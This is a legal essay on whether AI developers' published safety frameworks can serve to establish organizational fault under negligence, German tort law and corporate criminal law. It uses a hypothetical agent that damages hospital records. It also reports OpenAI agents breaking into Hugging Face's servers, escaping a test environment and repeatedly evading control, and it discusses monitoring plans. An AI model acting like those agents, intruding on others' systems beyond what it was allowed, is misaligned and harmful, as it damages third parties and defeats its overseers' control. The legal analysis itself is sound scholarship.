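# Organizational Fault and the Enforcement of AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

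## Safety frameworks and what it means to enforce them

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards it applies and who inside the company decides. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Lawyers have since taken an interest in them for a largely unrelated purpose, establishing organizational fault. Many legal systems can hold an organization liable for defects in its structure, such as a task assigned to nobody, a lack of supervision or a warning that reached no one, even where no single employee did wrong. To find such fault, a court needs some idea of how the organization should have worked, and a safety framework is the developer's own account of that.

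### What a framework contains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer to publish a safety framework, releasing its original Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, the early policy defined levels of model capability, set required safeguards for each level, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December.

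The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later added more names. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each signatory agreed to publish a framework, to state the thresholds at which it would find a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also undertook to back their governance by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, and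 this commitment bears more directly on organizational fault.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a convenient example of a current safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on the policy's web page on December 2.

Anthropic's safety framework starts from four capability thresholds, which describe what AI systems would have to be able to do before heightened precautions apply. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic will treat the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline pace and automation plausibly accounts for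 a substantial part of the doubling.

Evaluations are tests that help a developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic promises to publish the results and its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. It concedes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive.

Anthropic ties safeguards to these thresholds. For the lower weapons threshold, they include automated filters on what the model will answer, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. For automated research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it will collect logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, human or AI. This plan is now relevant because Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived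 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones.

A framework also sets out who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the decision. The officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy and receiving staff reports of noncompliance. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

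Anthropic can also change the text. The chief executive and the officer propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The changelog lists nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

The promises in this document differ in strength, which matters to anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to them. The words "We commit" introduce the governance measures. The safeguards for each threshold appear in a column headed "our plan as a company", which a footnote describes as a summary of "commitments". Goals in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations for the whole industry unilaterally, although it expects to meet some of them. The promise about the safeguards in a Risk Report is perhaps the hardest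 to pin down. Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy departures, while making "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. A developer bound only by this promise could drop a safeguard and still comply, provided it reported the change afterward.

Still, parts of these texts are precise enough that a violation would be clear. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the safety consequences minimal, but a court could identify a missed deadline without any expertise in AI.

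OpenAI's framework is less settled. In July 2026, the company's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). By August it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. The company keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the California and EU statutes that now attach legal duties to such documents. Anthropic likewise calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses statutory requirements elsewhere.

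Anthropic's safety framework is voluntary in the sense that nobody forced the company to write it, but that does not mean the company can ignore it without legal consequences.

### The elements of negligence

The most general route to such consequences in common-law countries is a claim in negligence. The claimant has to establish four things.

*Duty.* The defendant must have owed the claimant reasonable care. This is usually easy to establish where someone's activity threatens physical injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that the duty does not come from a contract. A developer can therefore owe care to people who have never used its products.

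*Breach* means that the defendant took less care than the law demands. Courts draw on precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry standards to decide how much care is required (the standard of care). A safety framework would be used in a negligence case mainly to show breach, as evidence of the precautions a reasonable developer takes or those this developer thought necessary.

*Causation.* The claimant must show that the breach led to the harm. Ordinarily this means showing that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care, and that harm of this sort was foreseeable.

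The claimant must have suffered damage, meaning a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Courts are much more willing to award money for injury and property damage than for purely financial loss, and they normally award nothing for a near miss.

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law. But they found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, so nobody could confidently predict how a court would define the developer's duty or recognize a breach. Their example was hypothetical in May 2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

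### Three senses of "enforceable"

People who ask whether a safety framework is enforceable may mean quite different things, and a framework can be enforceable in one sense but not another.

Enforcing a safety framework may mean having a court order the developer to do what it said it would. The court would usually issue an injunction, which commands a party to do something or to stop doing it, and disobeying one is contempt of court. An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can seek an injunction on the public's behalf where a statute or public nuisance law allows it. A private person generally needs a threatened or continuing injury of their own, or a contract with the developer that contains the promise. An injunction is attractive because a judge can in principle grant it before the worst harm occurs.

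They may instead mean that an authority would punish the breach. An attorney general or a regulator can pursue civil penalties, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges. These officials do not always have to show that anyone suffered a loss, but they do need a law that makes the conduct punishable, because breaking a promise to the public is not an offense in itself. They might allege that the developer deceived its customers, or that it violated a statute requiring it to follow its own framework.

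Or they may mean that a victim would recover damages. The injured person sues after the harm, and the framework matters only to the extent that it helps prove one of the four elements. A shareholder can also sue for money, but over a different loss. The usual claim is that the directors' neglect cost the company money, and any recovery goes to the company, not the victim.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, combined two of these in the suit he filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also demands penalties and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its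 own internal policies". OpenAI has so far responded that Bonta singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to be compensated.

Van der Merwe and colleagues divide the incentives on developers slightly differently, into rules that require precautions beforehand, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages once harm has occurred. If forced to choose, they would prefer regulation to lawsuits, because damages come late and a company can't pay more than it has. These reasons are also relevant to safety frameworks.

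### Developer D

A hypothetical case makes these routes easier to compare. Developer D publishes a safety framework promising to monitor all the AI agents it runs internally and to report any behavior outside permitted bounds to a safety committee. The monitoring team is understaffed and the committee never meets, but every employee follows the instructions they have. One of D's agents then gets into a hospital's computer systems and damages its records, costing the hospital $40 million.

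This scenario is plausible. D's promise resembles Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan, and the silence inside D resembles what California Attorney General Bonta alleges about OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from Hugging Face. Bonta also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

In its negligence claim, the hospital need not be D's customer to be owed a duty, although D may argue that corrupted data is a financial loss and not damage to property. The $40 million is a loss either way. Breach is the difficult element. Neither the analyst, who read as many alerts as one person can, nor the engineer, who started the agent according to the manual, was careless. Any fault lay in the arrangement, which had a team too small for its task and a committee that did not meet. Causation is deliberately left open, since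 the facts do not establish whether a full team would have noticed the agent in time, or whether a committee that met would have done anything about it.

An attorney general might also ask for an order requiring D to staff the team and convene the committee, or for penalties on the ground that D's published promise misled the public. A prosecutor could act too, but would need an offense that a company can commit without a guilty employee. If D ends up bearing the $40 million loss, its shareholders might sue the directors for never asking whether the committee met.

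### The argument to be tested

The case for using safety frameworks as the measure of organizational fault has four steps, and it fails if any of them does.

1. *Courts can fault a structure.* In many disputes they never have to, because some employee was careless and the employer answers for that employee's wrong. D's facts exclude this. Liability without any fault would also help the hospital, but US courts are reluctant to extend it to new activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. So the hospital needs a rule that treats the missing staff and the idle committee as D's own wrong.

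2. *A framework can define the structure that the law requires.* Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the US, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Their example is a risk-management standard from NIST, a federal agency. A company's own promises are a harder case. D can say that it aimed higher than the law demands, and that a court should not penalize it for ambition.

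3. *Claimants can prove the breach and the harm.* The staffing tables, the alert logs and the committee's empty minute book are all in D's hands. Even a state may struggle to get at such records: Bonta complains that OpenAI met subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. A private victim may never learn that an AI system was involved at all.

4. *Enforcement would not hollow out the text.* If D loses because it promised to monitor "all" agents, its lawyers can make the next version promise "appropriate" monitoring. Anthropic's 2024 review gives some idea of the pull in that direction. Having missed a three-month deadline by three days, the company lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing as it explained, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It did this with no lawsuit in prospect. Should liability make every developer write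 that way, the hospital could win its $40 million and the next victim would have no promise left to cite.

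## Fault in the organization, vicarious liability and strict liability

Organizational fault, which German lawyers call *Organisationsverschulden*, is carelessness in arranging a business rather than in doing its work. Matusche-Beckmann points out in *Das Organisationsverschulden* (2001) that the German word could refer to any liability that falls on an organization, or only to liability for organizing badly. She uses it in the narrower sense, which excludes the many grounds of company liability that have nothing to do with the company's structure but can include a landlord who organizes the work of a single caretaker badly.

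Poor organization is not usually a wrong in itself. Matusche-Beckmann observes that private law mostly requires results and leaves the means to whoever owes them. A debtor must pay on time, for example, but no court will ask how he keeps track of his bills. Likewise, the hospital could not sue Developer D merely because D's safety committee never met. The committee's failure to meet becomes relevant once D's agent has damaged the hospital's records, because the hospital then needs a reason why D should bear the $40 million.

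### Three claims against Developer D

The hospital's lawyers would ordinarily begin with vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the work. The claimant has to prove nothing against the employer except that it employed the wrongdoer. The claim fails against D because the analyst and the engineer both did what careful people would have done in their place, so neither committed a wrong for which D could be liable. Vicarious liability depends on an employee's wrong, however well or badly D was managed.

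Strict liability does not require carelessness, so the hospital would only have to show that D's activity harmed it. But it would first have to find a rule covering that activity, and that would be difficult. German legislators have enacted such rules for particular hazards, including cars, railways, nuclear plants, medicines and genetic engineering. Product liability covers defects in goods that a manufacturer has put on the market, but D was running its agent in-house.

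Article 5:101 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code that a group of scholars adopted in 2005, is more general and covers abnormally dangerous activities, but only if they are not in common use and carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes all due care. The hospital would have to argue that the risk remains however careful D is, while also arguing, to show fault, that a bigger monitoring team would have stopped the agent. Lawyers may plead both in the alternative, although the evidence for one claim tends to weaken the other.

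A claim for organizational fault concerns how D organized its work. The hospital would argue that a careful developer running such agents would have hired enough people to read the alerts and made sure that somebody received their reports. The hospital does not have to show that any particular analyst was careless, but it does have to show that D organized the work carelessly. D can defend itself by showing that its arrangement was reasonable, which would not be a defense to strict liability.

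A company can organize itself only through people, so somebody at D decided how many analysts to hire. Matusche-Beckmann cites the jurist Karl Larenz's view that a company is liable for its own fault if its organization does not ensure that all staff get the instruction and supervision they need. On this view, the fault lies in the organizing, which is the job of those at the top, rather than in the conduct of the people at the bottom. The hospital does not have to identify which director should have done this job to prove that nobody did it.

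German courts have been stricter about claims of deliberate wrongdoing. In *Keine Haftung der Audi AG* (2020), a diesel-emissions case, the regional court in Kempten (LG Kempten) held that a claim for intentional and immoral harm requires the court to establish which natural person acted. Organizational fault is a form of negligence, so it would not help a claimant prove that D intended harm.

### How German courts came to fault the firm itself

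German tort law has no general vicarious liability of the English or American kind. Its nearest equivalent is § 831 of the Civil Code, under which anyone who "uses another person to perform a task" (LawEuro's English text) must pay for damage that the other person unlawfully causes in performing it. But an employer avoids liability if it proves that it took proper care in choosing the employee and, where the job required it, in equipping and supervising them. It also avoids liability if it proves that the damage would have happened even with such care.

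The employer is therefore liable for its own fault, which the court presumes. *§ 831 I BGB Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen*, a student outline (Bezzenberger, 2005), separates two presumptions: that the employer was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. The employer may rebut either one. Contract law is harsher, because under § 278 a party to a contract answers for its helpers' faults and cannot excuse itself, a contrast drawn in a course script from Saarland University. The hospital has no contract with D, so it cannot use § 278.

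Under § 831, the claimant has to prove little. Texas Law's *Tort Law*, a collection of English notes on German judgments, includes a 1957 decision about a passenger who fell when a tram started moving. Germany's highest civil court held that the passenger had to prove only that an employee had caused the injury, not that the employee was at fault. The tram company could still avoid liability by proving that its employee had followed the traffic rules.

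How much supervision an employer must prove depends on the job. In 1966 a butcher avoided liability for his delivery driver's collision, although he had made no covert inspections, because he or his representative often rode along. In 1969 a bus company that had trained its driver still lost because it should also have issued warnings and carried out inspections.

Large firms could escape liability under § 831 more easily than small ones. In a 1951 case that Texas Law also summarizes, a manager who had hired and was supervising a 16-year-old laborer sent him to move gasoline with a horse, which bolted and injured someone. The court held that § 831 required the owner to take care only in selecting and supervising the manager. German lawyers call this the decentralized exculpatory proof. A craftsman with three workers must show that he selected and supervised all three carefully, while the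 head of a company with thousands of employees need only show this for a few senior managers. Matusche-Beckmann explains that the legislators had mainly pictured small farms and workshops, where this problem hardly arises.

Under the same 1951 judgment, the owner still had to provide general oversight of the enterprise, and failing to do so would make him liable under § 823(1), the general rule on negligent and intentional injury to another's body, health, property and similar rights. He could delegate the hiring and supervision of laborers, but not the duty to make sure that somebody was overseeing the whole. Matusche-Beckmann traces this line of cases back to 1907.

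Several later cases resemble D's situation. In a 1956 case, a landlord had left a 76-year-old tenant to sand an icy path, and the manager who should have checked on her had three blocks to look after. When someone slipped, the landlord was liable for inadequate supervision, apparently because the manager had too much to do. In a 1952 case, a patient contracted syphilis through a transfusion from a donor who had been through only one test. The doctor in charge of the hospital had never told his colleagues about the safety rules on transfusions. In 1975 an oil company was liable for waste that its disposal contractor had let into the groundwater. The company was free to use an independent contractor, but it had chosen this one carelessly and should have kept some control. Likewise, D could not easily avoid its duties by paying an outside firm to watch its agents.

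Matusche-Beckmann sorts organizational duties by subject. A business must have enough people to control the dangers it creates, ensure that they are suitable, give general instructions and arrange supervision, and provide the necessary equipment. A business that fails to do any of these is negligent only if it could have foreseen the danger and could reasonably have been expected to take the missing measure. More can be expected of it when the danger is grave than when it is slight.

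The burden of proof is less favorable to the claimant under § 823(1) than under § 831, because the claimant must ordinarily prove the breach. An Oxford report, *Civil liabilities for human rights violations Germany* (2022), lists this burden among the hurdles that make human rights claims for damages rare in Germany. Courts have sometimes eased it, though the hospital would be unwise to rely on that. In a case from the early 1950s, a motorcyclist hit a fallen telegraph pole, and the court held the postal service liable for poor maintenance unless it could prove that none of its responsible officers was to blame.

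§ 31 also makes a company answer for its directors and other senior representatives, even if it selected and supervised them well. This gave companies a reason to leave important tasks to people too junior to fall under the rule. So if a company should have given the person responsible for some area the standing of a senior representative and did not, courts treat it as though it had. The representative need not be a director or even an employee. In 1967 the court applied § 31 to the branch manager of a credit-information agency, who worked under an agency contract and had been inventing reports on car buyers who did not exist.

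The fiction would be of limited use against D, because it still requires that the person in question breached a duty. The fiction would help the hospital if D's head of monitoring had known that the team was too small and kept quiet. But if the head of monitoring was as careful as everyone else, the hospital has to return to § 823(1).

### An exploding container

On January 4, 1989, a freight container exploded at a German railway station. It normally carried fruit and vegetables, but a Swiss forwarding company had used it for paint thinner and glue. The railway sued the company for about 686,000 marks. The case reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, which considered all three German routes to liability on the same facts in *VI ZR 408/94* (1996).

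The railway failed to establish organizational fault under § 823(1) because the Bundesgerichtshof considered the company's arrangements for dangerous goods sufficient. The company had been training its staff in dangerous goods since 1985 and had set up a central coordination office in 1987, with detailed written instructions. Its dangerous-goods coordinator had taken a 24-hour course and reported to management from time to time.

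The court also refused to apply the fiction under § 31 because A., though he had a responsible job, did not represent the company in his area and was comparable to a senior clerk. The result might be different for someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive.

Under § 831, however, the company had not yet done enough. A. had been sending dangerous goods in unsuitable containers for some time, and no check by management had uncovered it. The Bundesgerichtshof reasoned that a court may infer inadequate supervision when a dangerous state of affairs has lasted a while. The company therefore had to state how often A. reported, what he reported, and whether management had ever picked out individual shipments and asked him to explain his precautions. It did not have to hire an outside expert, since experienced managers could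 follow A.'s explanations themselves. The court sent the case back for findings on these points.

The company's structure was thus good enough to defeat one claim, but another survived because the company had not shown how the structure worked in practice. I think the burden of proof partly explains the difference. Under § 831, the gaps in the record counted against the company.

It is therefore risky for an AI developer to rely on the text of its safety framework. D's framework describes a monitoring team and a committee, much as the forwarding company's instructions described its coordination office. But the forwarding company's management had at least received reports, whereas D's committee never met and so received none. The hospital would therefore have a better case under § 823(1) than the railway did, provided it could find out that the committee had never met.

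### Duties that an employer cannot hand on

English courts arrived at a similar idea in response to a different gap in the law. Under the old doctrine of common employment, workers could not hold their employer vicariously liable for a fellow worker's negligence. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English*, reported in 1938, a miner named English was leaving at the end of a day shift when the haulage machinery started and crushed him before he could reach a refuge. isurv's *Cases* records that stopping the haulage on the main roads during shift changes was common practice and part of a safe system of work.

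The House of Lords held that the mining company owed its workers a personal duty to provide a safe system of work. Lord Wright described the duty as providing competent staff, adequate equipment, and a proper system with effective supervision. An employer could not discharge this duty by delegating it to employees, even if it had selected them with care and skill. English law is much harsher on employers on this point than § 831, under which proof of careful selection and supervision is a defense. Casemine's *Vicarious Liability Affirmed* discusses the case under the heading of vicarious liability, which obscures the fact that the company was liable for breaching its own duty.

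In *Speed v Swift* (1943), Lord Greene read "system" broadly. He said that it may include the physical layout of the job, the sequence of the work, warnings and special instructions, and that an employer may have to modify it as circumstances change. This would suit a developer whose agents become more capable every few months. However, the duty protects only the employer's own workers, so D would not owe it to the hospital.

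Pennsylvania's doctrine of corporate negligence protects outsiders, although only patients so far. Linda Thompson was taking a blood thinner when she arrived at Nason Hospital after a car accident in 1978. Her doctor there was a general practitioner whom the hospital allowed to treat patients but did not employ. Over three days she lost all movement on her left side, and another hospital then found a large blood clot in her brain. She sued Nason Hospital, arguing among other things that it had ignored its own rules on consulting specialists.

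Hospitals had once been immune from such suits as charities. By this time, Justice Zappala wrote in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), they had become sophisticated corporations that coordinated their patients' care. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court therefore recognized four duties that a hospital owes its patients directly:

- to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment;
- to select and retain only competent physicians;
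- to oversee everyone who practices medicine within its walls;
- to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care.

The hospital cannot delegate these duties, and the patient does not have to prove that any third party was negligent. But the court held that the hospital is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defect or procedure that created the harm, and its negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The decision let Thompson's claim go to trial but did not settle whether the hospital was liable.

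Later courts asked what distinguishes a hospital's own negligence from the mistakes of its staff. In *Corey v. Wilkes-Barre Hospital Company, LLC*, Judge Olson (2023) reviewed their answers. The most useful comes from *Edwards v. Brandywine Hospital* (1995), in which a patient developed a serious infection after staff had left an intravenous line in his hand for several days. He made five complaints against the hospital, including that a doctor had discharged him too early and that the laboratory's procedure for passing on results was deficient. Four failed, mostly because he had no evidence that the hospital knew or should have known of a problem. The surviving complaint concerned a hospital rule that allowed staff to leave such lines in place for up to 72 hours. If the rule was inadequate, the hospital should have known that it was, and following the rule caused the infection, then the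 hospital itself was negligent, even if the nurses had obeyed the rule exactly.

Like D's employees, the nurses in that example carefully follow a bad rule, and the fault lies with the institution that made it.

Pennsylvania courts call this "systemic negligence" and still require it. According to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's *Corey v. Wilkes-Barre Hosp. Co., LLC*, the claim in that case failed because the plaintiff's expert criticized what "they" should have done without identifying the hospital as the party at fault. The hospital's lawyers at Burns White (2024) reported that the state's supreme court declined to hear an appeal.

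German courts, too, have imposed organizational duties under § 823 on hospitals where outside physicians treat their own patients, as in *Organisationspflichten des Belegkrankenhausträgers* (1996). Pennsylvania's version of these duties probably could not be extended to D. *Suing a Pennsylvania Hospital for Corporate Negligence* notes that courts there have extended it to health maintenance organizations and to medical practices that operate as corporations. But those businesses also look after patients, while D never undertook to look after the hospital whose records it damaged. The hospital would have to rely on ordinary negligence and cite *Thompson* as an analogy, to show that a court can examine staffing and rules directly.

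### Making the enterprise disprove its fault

The Principles of European Tort Law are not binding, but Article 4:202 shows what a rule on organizational fault for businesses in general might look like. It makes an enterprise that uses "auxiliaries or technical equipment" liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output, unless the enterprise proves that it met the required standard of conduct. A defect is any deviation from the standards one can reasonably expect of that enterprise, its products or its services.

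The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them before the burden of proof shifts to the enterprise. If the reason for the defect remains unknown, the enterprise avoids liability by showing that it took the required care, whereas a manufacturer under ordinary product liability would be liable.

How much the hospital gains from the shift in the burden of proof depends on how it describes the defect. If it alleges that D's monitoring team was too small, it must establish what size of team could be expected of a developer like D. By then it has nearly proved carelessness too, and D has little left to disprove. The hospital would do better to allege that an enterprise like D should not have agents that break into strangers' computers. That defect is visible from outside, and D would then have to explain its staffing, alerts and committee, which it knows far more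 about than the hospital does.

A separate provision, Article 4:201, lets a court reverse the burden of proving fault when an activity is especially dangerous, based on the likelihood and seriousness of the possible damage. A developer that has published a framework about catastrophic risks from its own models would have difficulty arguing that the danger is slight.

### Three hard cases

*Careful employees in a poor system.* These are D's actual facts. D could probably escape liability under § 831, as the tram company could have, by proving that its analyst and engineer did everything properly. Their good conduct is irrelevant under § 823(1), and the case of the landlord's overworked manager is a fairly close precedent. The hospital must show that the team was too small for a danger D could foresee and that it was reasonable to expect a larger one. It must also establish an injury to its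 property or a similar right, since German tort law, as the Saarland University script explains, does not protect wealth as such. A court applying the approach in *Thompson* would also consider knowledge. D's managers may truthfully say they assumed the committee was meeting, but constructive knowledge is enough, and they could have found out by asking for the minutes.

Now suppose that D has plenty of analysts and a committee that meets every month, but one analyst ignores a clear alert. English and American courts would hold D vicariously liable, and the hospital would not need to mention D's structure. In Germany, D could escape liability by proving that it selected and supervised the analyst carefully, so the hospital might recover nothing, except perhaps from the analyst. Even then, organizational fault should not make D liable. If a single lapse were enough to show that a system was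 bad, having a good system would give D no defense.

It is hard to tell when individual lapses amount to a fault in the organization. In *Whittington v. Episcopal Hospital* (2001), staff sent home a pregnant woman with dangerously high blood pressure, later left her in a waiting room for nearly 14 hours and failed to take basic precautions after her delivery. She died. The court found that these failures, taken together, breached the hospital's own duty to oversee its staff. Olson warned that if courts read such cases too broadly, corporate negligence would merge into vicarious liability. The *Bundesgerichtshof* relied on duration instead. One bad shipment might have been A.'s mistake, but a practice that went on unnoticed also counted against management. Duration seems the more useful test for a developer, because a backlog of unread alerts that has grown for months is probably the company's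 fault, even if a single missed alert is the analyst's.

The agent that damaged the hospital's records did something that would obviously be a wrong if an employee had done it. But vicarious liability requires a person who commits a wrong, and § 831 likewise refers to "another person". If D had sent a human hacker, German courts would presume that D had chosen or supervised him badly. Read literally, § 831 creates no such presumption for software, so the hospital has to prove D's carelessness itself. The hospital could point to the engineer who started the agent, but the engineer followed the manual. A court might avoid this odd difference between hackers and software by applying § 831 to AI agents by analogy, but it would then have to decide what careful selection of an agent means.

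Organizational fault is better suited to this case because it has always covered machines as well as people. Matusche-Beckmann includes choosing, operating and maintaining equipment among the things a business must organize. Lord Wright's duty and the first duty in *Thompson* both extend to equipment, and Article 4:202 expressly mentions equipment. *Organisationspflichten und Organisationsverschulden* (Steege, 2022) includes a hospital's use of AI and treats organizational duties as a way of managing its risks. A court can therefore ask who was watching D's agent without deciding whether the agent is more like an employee or a piece of equipment.

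### Strict liability under another name?

Critics of organizational fault suspect that it is fault in name only. Matusche-Beckmann herself warns that lawyers are quick to allege it and that such a vague concept could undermine the principle that liability depends on fault. She notes that after an accident it is usually easy to name a measure that would have prevented it, and that courts then infer fault from the measure's absence. If D had employed twenty analysts, the hospital could argue that D needed thirty. Two Pennsylvania judges dissented in *Thompson* for a related reason. In a passage that Olson quotes, Justice Flaherty objected to treating hospitals "as guarantors of the quality of care" that independent doctors provide.

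The usual reply is that defendants can win by showing that they were careful, and sometimes do. The forwarding company defeated the charge of organizational fault even though its container had exploded. Under true strict liability, the company's training courses and coordination office would have been irrelevant. Brandywine Hospital defeated four of the five complaints against it, and the court said that this kind of liability is "still fault based".

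This answers part of the objection, because it shows that courts do not find organizational fault whenever something goes wrong. But it does not tell a developer in advance how many analysts are enough. If a company can learn what a rule requires only after an accident, then for planning purposes the rule is hard to distinguish from strict liability. Matusche-Beckmann acknowledges that the requirements must vary with the size and danger of the business, but that every business also needs to be able to predict them. Reversing the burden of proof makes the problem worse, since a careful company with poor records may also lose.

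The hindsight problem is smaller if someone named the missing measure before the accident. D published its promises about monitoring and the committee before anybody knew that an agent would get into a hospital. The hospital can therefore cite a precaution that D itself thought worth taking, instead of inventing one in hindsight. D will reply that it promised more than reasonable care required.

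## Criminal and regulatory tests of corporate failure

On March 6, 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked on him had gone to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked the company for a warning light but did not get one. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

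Prosecutors charged the company, which had by then become P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. In 1990 the trial judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter but told the jury to acquit this one. English law treated a crime as the company's own only if someone senior enough to be its "controlling mind" had committed it, and the evidence did not show that any such person was guilty. The judge also refused to combine the smaller failings of several managers. The company's poor system, which Sheen had described at length, was not enough to convict it.

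In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided who counts as a company's controlling mind. A Tesco supermarket had charged more for washing powder than its poster promised, after the shop's manager failed to check the shelves. The Lords held that a shop manager was not the company's controlling mind, so Tesco avoided conviction. This rule favored large companies, much as the decentralized exculpatory proof did in Germany, because the people who make the mistakes in a large company rarely sit on its board.

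Parliament has since relaxed the rule. A company has been liable since December 2023 for economic crimes that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. In February 2025, the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a provision extending this liability to all offenses. But a senior manager must still commit the offense, and nobody at Developer D committed one, so a prosecutor would need a test that does not require a guilty individual.

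### Bad management as the offense

Under section 1 of the UK's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organization is guilty of an offense if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a person's death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed that person. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of the organization. Senior management's conduct must also be a substantial element in the breach. Senior managers are those who play a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole organization or a substantial part of it.

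The duty must already exist in the law of negligence. Qualifying duties include those connected with any commercial activity and with the use of any "plant, vehicle or other thing", which is probably broad enough to cover a developer running AI agents on its own servers.

Under section 8, jurors deciding whether a breach was gross must consider whether the organization broke health and safety legislation, how seriously, and how much risk of death this posed. They may also consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that probably encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. Under this provision, P&O's prosecutors could have presented the refused warning light and the habit of sailing without a report on the doors as evidence against the company itself.

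The jury may also consider health and safety guidance, but only from an authority that enforces health and safety law, so a developer's safety framework does not qualify. A prosecutor could still introduce the framework as one of the organization's policies, or under section 8(4), which allows jurors to consider anything else they find relevant, but the jury could give it little weight in either case.

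The fine is unlimited, although the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million. If the prosecution applies, the court can also order the organization to remedy the breach and any related deficiency in its policies, systems or practices. Failing to comply is a further offense. Such orders are unusual in criminal law, which mostly punishes offenders without directing how they should reorganize.

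The first conviction came in 2011, when a court fined Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings £385,000 after a trial pit collapsed on a geologist, Alex Wright. Most later defendants were also small firms whose workers had fallen from roofs or died in machinery. A jury convicted one of them, Deco-Pak, in January 2022 after a robotic packing arm crushed a man. Senior managers in a small firm are often close to the work that killed someone, but in a large firm prosecutors have to trace a bad arrangement up to senior managers, so some of the difficulty in the P&O case remains.

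### Culture in place of a guilty mind

Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness, which a company has only figuratively. Section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code attributes that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offense. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or through the company's culture. For culture, the prosecutor can show either that it directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the violation, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

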